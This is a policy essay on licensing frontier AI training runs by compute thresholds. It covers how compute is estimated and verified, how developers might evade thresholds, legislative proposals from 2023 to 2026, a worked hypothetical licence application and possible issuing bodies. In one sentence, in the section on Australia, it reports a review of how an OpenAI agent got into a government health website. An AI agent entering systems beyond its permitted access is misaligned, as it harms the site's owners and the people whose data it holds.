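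In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers shifted to later training that uses little compute, because capabilities would climb while total compute barely rose. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025. Epoch AI's researcher, however, observes that models improved over a year without much growth in training compute, and he suspects that better data was the reason.

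For models that become risky below the threshold, Erben and colleagues point to the EU's approach. Compute only helps to decide which models carry extra duties there, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list because of its capabilities. This works for duties on finished models but not for an input licence, because the issuer has to decide before training, when there is no model to test.

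The issuer also cannot easily license use instead of training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A licence on use would therefore have to cover a vast number of small installations, unless dangerous uses turned out to need long computation on large clusters.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. They trail the best closed models by months. The files for the leading ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett regards the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A developer that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model may stay far below a compute threshold, even though another developer used a great deal of compute to train the base model.

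So the first premise holds only in a weaker form. The first model with a given dangerous capability will probably come from a very large training run, and later models will reach the same capability with less compute.

### Few makers and few owners

Compute easily passes the supply test, especially at the manufacturing stage. The UN's scientists say that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts of a chip together. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia leads, but Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Belfield says that many steps in making AI chips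 have between one and three manufacturers, while each controlled item in the nuclear supply chain has between 6 and 59.

Ownership of the finished chips is a little more spread out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| Owner | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could identify | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
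| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

Most of this computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor. But some of the largest owners, such as Google and Meta, also train frontier models, so the supplier and the applicant for a licence may be the same company.

### Turning 10^26 FLOP into chips

An inspector can estimate training compute by counting chips and the hours they operate. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40 percent of their peak rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts of electrical power, so the cluster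 would draw roughly 29 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office building could supply.

### Checking what a developer declares

Erben and colleagues describe a second way to reach the total, based on the model instead of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model that are active at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each active number, making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the prediction takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion of these numbers, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

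A regulator can ask for both estimates, compare them, and calculate a third from the electricity the run consumed. If a developer reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP based on its chip records, but the size of its model and data implies 2 × 10^26, the developer should have to explain the tenfold difference. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for routine use because it reveals less about how a developer designs its models. They would accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because a component fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

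This check is better at catching careless errors than fraud. The two methods can differ by a factor of two even when a developer reports honestly, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer could therefore understate a run's compute somewhat without raising suspicion. Because the developer supplies all the figures, a determined one could also falsify them consistently.

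The compute provider is a better source of evidence. For billing, it already records which customer used how many chips, for how long and how the chips were connected. Those records give an upper limit on the size of a training run, though they may not show whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones. They are also less useful when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

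A developer can reliably estimate its training compute only once it has fixed the design and committed the chips, which happens between a few days and two weeks before training starts. That leaves little time to review a licence application. Applying earlier would give the issuer more time, but the estimate would be rougher.

The rules also need to define which compute counts. Suppose a developer has an older model write 100 answers to each question and trains the new model on the best one. The compute used to generate the 99 rejected answers might or might not belong in the total, and the same goes for the compute used to train the older model. Without a clear definition, two honest developers could report quite different totals for the same work.

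### Runs that nobody declares

All of these checks require the regulator to know about the training run. To find runs it doesn't know about, it has to know who owns enough chips and what they are doing with them. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters using company announcements, compulsory reports and chip makers' sales records, with satellite images as a further resource. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

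Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15 percent of frontier chips, though it looked only for big sites and used public sources. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Our 29,000-chip cluster is well above that size, but a developer could instead use 10,000 chips for 290 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in about a year 10,000 chips will be able to finish the same training in 100 days. If it falls sixfold a year, that point comes after about seven months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

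Splitting a training run makes it even harder to find. A developer that needs 10^26 FLOP could do half the training with one provider and half with another, and each would see only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An office that received every provider's records could add the two halves if it could tell that both customers were the same developer working on the same model. One company might also train the base model and another continue training it.

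A developer can also spread a single run over many small sites. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), this makes inspections less useful, but whistleblowers and records that follow each chip from the factory could still expose it. Those records have to start early because nobody can reconstruct the history of millions of chips that have already changed hands.

### Keeping refused applicants away from chips

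Exclusion is the weakest of the four for compute today. A refusal takes effect immediately if the applicant depends on renting chips from a licensed domestic provider, but the applicant has three ways around it.

It can buy smuggled chips, which don't appear in the sales and financial records that regulators would search. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier chips have no known owner. Most may well belong to small, law-abiding firms, but 29,000 chips would be a small part of the total.

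A developer can avoid a licensing requirement by renting compute abroad, a workaround the UN's scientists identify. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need the cooperation of other governments, above all the United States. The US government can attach conditions to the chips it exports, but the Commerce Department's licence requirement depends partly on what the exporter knows about where the chips will go.

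Or the company may already own the chips. Suppliers then have nothing to withhold, and the licence becomes an ordinary legal ban that inspectors have to enforce on the premises, as the Stationers did with printers who had a press. Belfield suggests making future chip purchases conditional on compliance. That is a real threat to a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but the chips it already has would keep running. The authorities can cut the power to those chips if they are all in one monitored building.

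Engineers might eventually build the licence into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for the power to halt large training runs altogether and includes "offline licensing" among its tools. Under this scheme, a chip would need an electronic permit to keep working, even in its owner's data centre. The UN's scientists report that experts disagree sharply about whether hardware controls could be made secure enough for rival states to rely on. Some think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Most chips already in use would lack the feature anyway.

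### How long a compute licence would work

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and developers need a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold of this kind, set at a tenth of the largest known run. The licensing requirement no longer covers that capability once a developer can reach it with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold stays fixed, this takes log 10 / log *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

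The threshold may not stay fixed, however. The compute in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and a threshold that kept pace would let more and more through underneath. With fourfold growth, the time shrinks to log 10 / log 4*g*:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Fixed threshold | Threshold that rises fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
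| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

These figures assume that nobody publishes the model, copies its answers, or evades the licence, so the real delay would probably be shorter. A year's warning could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that a new model could exploit.

The table also shows a conflict between monitoring the leading developers and delaying particular dangers. A rising threshold suits the first purpose but shortens the delay for any given danger. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which should work for as long as the leaders keep using far more compute than everyone else.

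A body that wanted to keep one capability under licence permanently would have to lower its threshold every year. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a run that once needed 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 120 chips after five years. If it fell sixfold each year, the run would need about four, which fit in a single server. Barnett argues that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research into better training methods as well.

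## Drafting a compute licence: what is licensed, to whom and above what threshold

A compute licensing law has to specify what firms can't do without a licence. It could require a licence to own more than a set number of chips, run a data centre, rent out compute or carry out a large training run. These rules would all restrict the use of the same chips, but they would bind different firms and leave different gaps.

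### Chips, buildings, rentals and training runs

Licensing the ownership of chips is the broadest option. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would require monitoring of any site with more computing power than about 16 H100s, or two ordinary AI servers. At 40 percent of their peak rate, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so an unmonitored site would need about 50 years to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning such a model would take about six months if it needed 1 percent as much compute. The treaty would ban the largest training runs rather than license them, and no government appears to have adopted it. If a country required a licence above the same limit, it would have to process applications from universities, hospitals and film studios that will never train a frontier model.

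A licence could also apply to data centres, which are fewer than chip owners and harder to hide. In May 2023, Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that proposed licences for developers of the most capable models and for operators of the data centres that handle them. The operators would have had to know who their customers were. Microsoft had an interest in this plan, since it was already a very large operator and supplied OpenAI with compute. It could easily have got a licence that might have stopped a smaller provider. Congress never enacted the plan. Licensing a data centre would not by itself control training, because the operator could use the same chips to train a very large model or to answer a million customers' questions.

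A licence for renting compute could use providers' billing records, but it would miss any developer that trains on its own chips, as Google and Meta do.

Most proposals would license the developer or its training run. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and hold a licence that depended on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

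Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal all later moved away from licensing. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a release. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would use compute only to decide which models to test.

Researchers were more cautious about licensing from the start. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a process for setting safety standards, a register to show regulators what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was one possible means, and an authority that punishes violations was another. A licence would cover deploying a model and "potentially" developing it. They suggested using very large compute as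 a first way to identify the relevant models, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law.

The register got furthest in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Permission at each stage of training

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains the most detailed plan for a training licence. It borrows the method by which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and it applies to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a large threshold:

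1. Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will progress, and proves that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place.
2. During training, the regulator monitors the run and lists the requirements that the model must meet before deployment. The developer plans an experiment for each one.
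3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer may deploy it and what precautions must continue.

The Training Authorization is an input licence, and the final card is a product approval. The plan combines them because a regulator that waits until deployment can't stop someone from stealing the model during training or the developer from using it internally. The comparison with aircraft is weakest for the product approval. Engineers know a great deal about why planes crash, but nobody has a complete list of what an AI model must not be able to do. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing the requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them among its five main difficulties.

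Belfield would introduce approval gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already prepare. Advance approval would come last. Each step would be useful even without the next. But Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the United States still had a reporting duty to build on, and Trump revoked that duty four months later.

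Al Ramiah and colleagues start with a system for stopping training runs and mention two possible triggers: a run of 10^25 FLOP, or a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their peak rate. The two triggers cover quite different firms. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth as large would be well under the capacity limit but could reach the same total in 29 days. A drafter who licenses clusters because they are easier to count would therefore need a much lower limit to cover such runs.

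### Why none of the existing rules is a licence to train

US export licences for AI chips depend on the destination and the user, so an American developer that fills a data centre in Ohio with American-owned chips doesn't need one, no matter how large a model it trains there.

Congress may tighten these controls. A bipartisan Senate bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), went to the Banking Committee in April. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some members pressed that month for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Neither effort would require a licence for training in the United States.

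In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later, and does not seem to have done so since. The rule would not have covered domestic customers, and a provider could have kept serving a foreign customer after reporting it.

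The European Union comes closer to regulating the training run itself. Since August 2025, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Passing the threshold puts the model in a class whose developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong there. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine developers that break the rules, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. This is a duty to notify rather than a licence, because the developer can train without waiting for the Commission's answer.

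### The June 2026 order and the Sanders bill

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Developers can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give officials access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that the section setting up the scheme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

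That disclaimer limits only what officials can do under one section of one order. Congress can still create a licence, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the scheme already works rather like a licence, because the government helps to choose who gets early access and keeps its test secret. In mid-June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models. Anthropic could not reliably do so, so it withdrew both and later restored one for a small group of approved cyber defenders. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to government-approved partners. These episodes suggest that officials can control a release without a licensing law, but all of these models had already finished training.

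The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would cover training as well. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) emphasises federal approval before deployment, but Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need authorisation to develop advanced models, and could lose that authorisation. The bill would therefore combine a training licence with a product approval, both issued by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Labs would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

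Licensing would begin only after a pause. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Meta used about four times that many to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in 2024 for anyone to download. Taken literally, the pause would forbid a small company to fine-tune its own copy of that model on a handful of chips, which a law about frontier training probably shouldn't do unintentionally.

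The bill is still in committee in both chambers and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so the bill's sponsors can try again, though Trump can veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a milder idea, a compulsory framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Such a framework could regulate how developers train these models without making them ask permission.

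### Choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

The two usual thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and several well-known models fall between them, including GPT-4 (2023), which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 100-day run needs about 2,900 H100s to reach the lower threshold and 29,000 to reach the higher one. At an assumed $2 per H100 per hour, renting the chips would cost about $14 million for the smaller run and $140 million for the larger.

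A threshold of 10^25 would bring the licensing body many more applicants than one of 10^26, including firms well behind the leaders, and would take longer to become obsolete as training methods improved. The higher threshold would limit the work to a few large firms. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern 5 to 10 companies that each train such a model once or twice a year, so a body that licensed only those runs would review 5 to 20 applications a year and could spend weeks on each.

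Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, since a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP produces practically the same model as one of 10^26. The body could require developers to notify it of runs that use half the threshold or more, so that it would at least know how many were ending just below the threshold.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report the common criticism that as compute got cheaper, this threshold would cover more and more models behind the frontier. A later amendment therefore required that a covered model also cost at least $100 million. But a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the law would stop covering it once the price fell below $1.44 per chip-hour, even though the model would be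 just as capable. The cost test protects small firms from paperwork, but it doesn't suit a licence meant to control a dangerous capability, because it removes the licence just as more people can afford the training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

### Who may change the threshold

Legislators have given this power to very different people:

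| Law or bill | Threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, without a full new law |
| Sanders–Casar bill, in committee | 10^25 operations | The new department's secretary, every year |
| S. 2938, a bill from 2025 | 10^26 operations | The Energy Secretary, with Congress's approval |

The details of the last bill come from a summary by Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. The bill's rule protects developers from a secretary who wants to regulate everything, but Congress could easily take two years to approve a change. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 in those two years.

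A drafter also has to tell whoever holds this power what the threshold is for. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it keeps covering only a small number of frontier models. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to keep up with better methods, which usually means lowering it. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. In its simplest form the rule would be:

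new threshold = old threshold × (compute the new model used / compute the old model used)

If a model matched GPT-4 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-4 needed, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall by the same proportion, to 2 × 10^24. The panel would use a broad set of tests and leave a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. A law that only told the panel to keep the threshold "up to date" would let it raise or lower the threshold, and developers would have good reason to argue for raising it.

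### Judging the model or the firm instead

Compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, so licensing those capabilities directly would seem better. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials can do this because the model already exists when they test it.

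A training licence is issued before the model exists, so the licensing body can't test the model first. Belfield points out that regulators often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, when somebody may already have stolen it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test for known dangers can't find unknown ones. The developer can forecast capabilities from its smaller models, as *Certified Safe* would require, and a licensing body could use the forecast to decide how closely to watch the run. Using the forecast to decide whether the developer needs a licence at all would be risky, because a developer could avoid needing one by predicting a mediocre model.

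Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the firm. Their trigger might be a threshold for yearly spending on AI research or compute, which would probably cover 5 to 10 companies in the United States. They argue that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the compute used to run it, neither of which counts as training compute. Some risks also aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the firm's safety systems or stealing a secret training method. These are good reasons to inspect a developer as a whole, since a licence for a single training run would miss most of these problems.

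Spending is a less convincing trigger for an input licence. It could cover a retailer that spends heavily on compute to recommend shoes, yet miss a newcomer that trains a dangerous model efficiently on a modest budget. Firms also report their spending after the fact, so one could finish its first frontier run before anyone noticed that it needed a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered firms would have to do, and still see some role for rules about models.

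California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, uses both tests. It applies to developers that train with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence. A licensing law could combine the tests similarly. A large developer would hold a general licence, renewed every few years after an inspection, and would also need permission for each run above the compute threshold. A small developer would need only the permission for each such run.

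### Conditions and grounds for refusal

A licence for a training run needs a compute limit, a named site and an end date. Without them, a developer could use the same licence to train a second model.

Security conditions are harder to set. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection against theft, and says that no company met the third in 2024. That level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not the best state hackers. A body that required it in 2024 would have had to refuse every applicant, which would have amounted to a ban. Legislators who want a ban should vote for one openly. Otherwise, the body needs to announce a stricter standard far enough ahead for firms to meet it.

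Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. A body could turn this into a rule that no run may use more than five times the compute of the applicant's last one, but that would favour the leaders. A firm whose largest model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP could go to 10^27, while one that had reached only 10^25 would have to stop at 5 × 10^25. Measuring the jump from the most capable model anyone had already trained and tested would be fairer and probably just as safe.

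The law should also list the grounds for refusing a licence, such as false information, poor security or the lack of a credible plan to stop the run if something goes wrong. A bare ban on "unsafe" training would be as vague as the Licensing Act's ban on "offensive" books, and it would let the body refuse any run it disliked.

### An application for 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer called Fenwick wants to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens, which would take 5.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Fenwick plans to rent 145,000 H100s for 100 days from a compute provider called Holt. Fenwick sends the licensing body these figures, a forecast of the model's abilities, a safety case and a security plan.

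Fenwick should apply before it signs a contract with Holt. A developer that has already signed a contract it cannot cancel will fight any refusal, and the body will know how much money a refusal would waste. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. Because Fenwick's compute estimate is still rough at this stage, it asks for a ceiling of 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP now and promises to confirm the exact plan shortly before it starts training.

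The body has ten days to say whether the application is complete. The law allows it only one request for further documents, because repeated requests could delay Fenwick indefinitely without a refusal.

Three outside engineers then review the plan. They can check the arithmetic in an afternoon and inspect Holt's buildings and networks in a few weeks. The forecast is harder to check, because Fenwick has extrapolated from smaller models and dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The engineers spend most of their time on how often Fenwick will test the model during training and who has the authority to stop it. If any of them work for a rival, they also learn how Fenwick designs its models.

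The law gives the body 90 days to decide, and must also set out what happens if the body misses that deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and *Certified Safe* notes that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked body will let dangerous runs through. If it counts as refusal, the body can reject Fenwick without giving a reason that Fenwick could challenge. An overdue application could instead go straight to the supervisor.

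On day 85 the body decides that Holt's security is too weak and that a thief could copy the finished model. It grants Fenwick a licence for only half the compute, 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This reduction achieves little. If methods improve sixfold a year, about five months of progress makes up for it. A thief would also find the smaller model nearly as useful.

Fenwick appeals on this point to the supervisor, which has 30 days and reviews the body's file rather than starting again. The supervisor finds that the smaller limit would not solve the security problem and sends the decision back. The body then grants the full amount on condition that Holt passes a new inspection. If Fenwick had lost, it could have gone to court, but a case might take a year. By then, better methods might have reduced the compute it needed to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would no longer have needed a licence.

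The final licence names Holt's site, expires after twelve months and requires Holt to switch off the chips if the run reaches the ceiling. It also requires Fenwick to pause for tests at successive doublings of compute, on about days 13, 25, 50 and 100. Doublings are a better choice than equal intervals because each doubling tends to add a similar amount of ability. The tests may still miss something, since a partly trained model often performs worse than a finished one that used the same compute.

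On day 50 the model proves far better at finding software flaws than Fenwick predicted, and the body suspends the run. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost about $7 million a day. Fenwick appeals again, but the chips must stay idle until the supervisor decides, because if the body is right, nobody could undo the harm from resuming the run. The supervisor must therefore decide within days, or the body could ruin a developer without ever proving its case. The Alpine Securities case suggests that the courts may insist on a prompt review anyway.

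The supervisor lets the run continue after Fenwick adds safeguards, and it finishes at 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The training licence then gives the body very little control, because Fenwick can copy the model, fine-tune it and run it on far fewer chips, and would still have it if the licence were revoked. The body could refuse Fenwick's next run, but it would need a separate legal power to control the finished model. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department such a power, letting it order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

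## Choosing the body that issues the licence

Four kinds of body could issue Fenwick's licence: a government agency, a supervised SRO, a private verifier with a state licence, or an unsupervised industry body. All four had prominent advocates in 2026, but nearly all of those advocates wanted someone to test finished models. A body designed for that would need new powers before it could decide whether Fenwick may use 145,000 chips.

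### A regulator on the model of the aviation authority

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay of 10 June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw one already in use, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would also require developers to publish their findings and show how they had reduced the risks.

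This is a product approval, so Fenwick could train its model first and seek approval afterwards. But an agency could start licensing training fairly easily, because its rules would already be legally binding and backed by penalties. It could also ask the intelligence services who was behind an applicant. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, so some of its staff already know the supply chain.

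The best argument for an agency is that its officials have no models of their own to sell. Under Amodei's proposal, it could also block a release from its first day. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* contrasts this with plans for an industry body that would begin with voluntary reviews. The same article notes that large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Anthropic has this advantage as much as its large rivals do.

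The civil-service pay limits that worry Thomas matter less for a licensing office than for a testing laboratory. Forty engineers could probably review the 5 to 20 applications a year. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $40 million, about 6 percent of the $696 million that Fenwick would pay to rent its chips for a single run. Congress could fund the office from the ordinary budget or charge applicants.

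Political control is a more serious problem. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas points out, so a board of commissioners with fixed terms offers less protection than it once did. When an agency blocks a release, it can produce test results, which the developer can dispute. Refusing a training run rests only on a forecast, so a developer would find it hard to prove that the real reason was political.

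Australia has chosen to regulate through an agency. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans to legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. It also released the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluations and rapid reporting of incidents. The duties would apply during training, but companies would not need permission to start training. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not published a draft law or a threshold.

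### Thomas's two designs for a supervised SRO

Mark Thomas designed two supervised SROs in 2026. In both, Congress would require frontier developers to join, members would help write the rules, and a federal agency would have to approve those rules. He changed much of the rest of the design between April and July.

In April, Thomas wanted the government to recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major frontier developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the developers would cover all its costs. In July, Thomas proposed that members elect the industry's representatives instead, because a seat for each firm makes the board too large and lets a single firm push for rules that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would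 need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

Thomas designs the board this carefully because he expects any supervisor to follow whichever party holds the White House. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He would build the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision, also proposed building on CAISI. Thomas considers the SEC a poor fit. It knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

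The body's staff would examine how members choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass the body's safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. The body could impose extra tests or stricter monitoring, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. The April design gave the body harsher formal powers, since it could itself suspend a model, impose fines and, in extreme cases, bar a developer from operating.

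An industry body may write only the minimum number of rules. Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's answer was inadequate. He would also give the supervisor control of the membership threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves. Both ideas would work well for a compute licence.

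Under the membership rule, a firm has to join if it maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. If Fenwick has never trained one that large, it would become a member only after its 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is over. The supervisor could designate a newcomer that had clearly arranged its affairs to escape the rules, but Fenwick has not done that. A body that licensed compute would need power over every firm that applied for a licence, including those that had never trained a large model.

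### Who pays, and what the money encourages

Thomas's July design would fund the body by charging compute providers, who would pass the charge on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten the body's income, and the charge would also reach foreign models running on American chips. The statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on compute.

If the body needs $200 million a year and customers spend $100 billion a year on the compute it covers, a charge of 0.2 percent would raise the money. The charge on Fenwick's run would be about $1.4 million. Google would owe the charge on chips it uses for its own models, so somebody would have to decide what those chips would have cost to rent.

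This is a sensible way to fund a body that tests models, but a body that licensed compute would earn more each time it granted a licence. It would lose $1.4 million by refusing Fenwick, and far more by limiting the whole industry to smaller training runs. The effect of one refusal is slight, but a designer can remove the incentive to grant licences altogether by charging each large data centre a flat yearly fee, or by charging an application fee that the body keeps whatever it decides.

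To collect the charge, the body would need audited figures from each provider on how much compute its customers had bought. Those figures would give a licensing body some of the records it needs, although a provider's total would not show which customer had trained what.

Thomas's proposal comes closest to controlling inputs in its rules for foreign models. Congress would forbid cloud companies to provide access to a foreign model unless the body had certified the American version. The supervisor would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and anyone who deployed one would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. Congress could use the same mechanism for training by forbidding cloud companies to supply more than 10^26 FLOP for an unlicensed training run. Thomas does not propose this, but his scheme already gives cloud companies most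 of the role this would require.

### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) calls for a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The FARO would set safety standards for the most capable models and verify before each release that the developer was following them. Industry would fund it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it.

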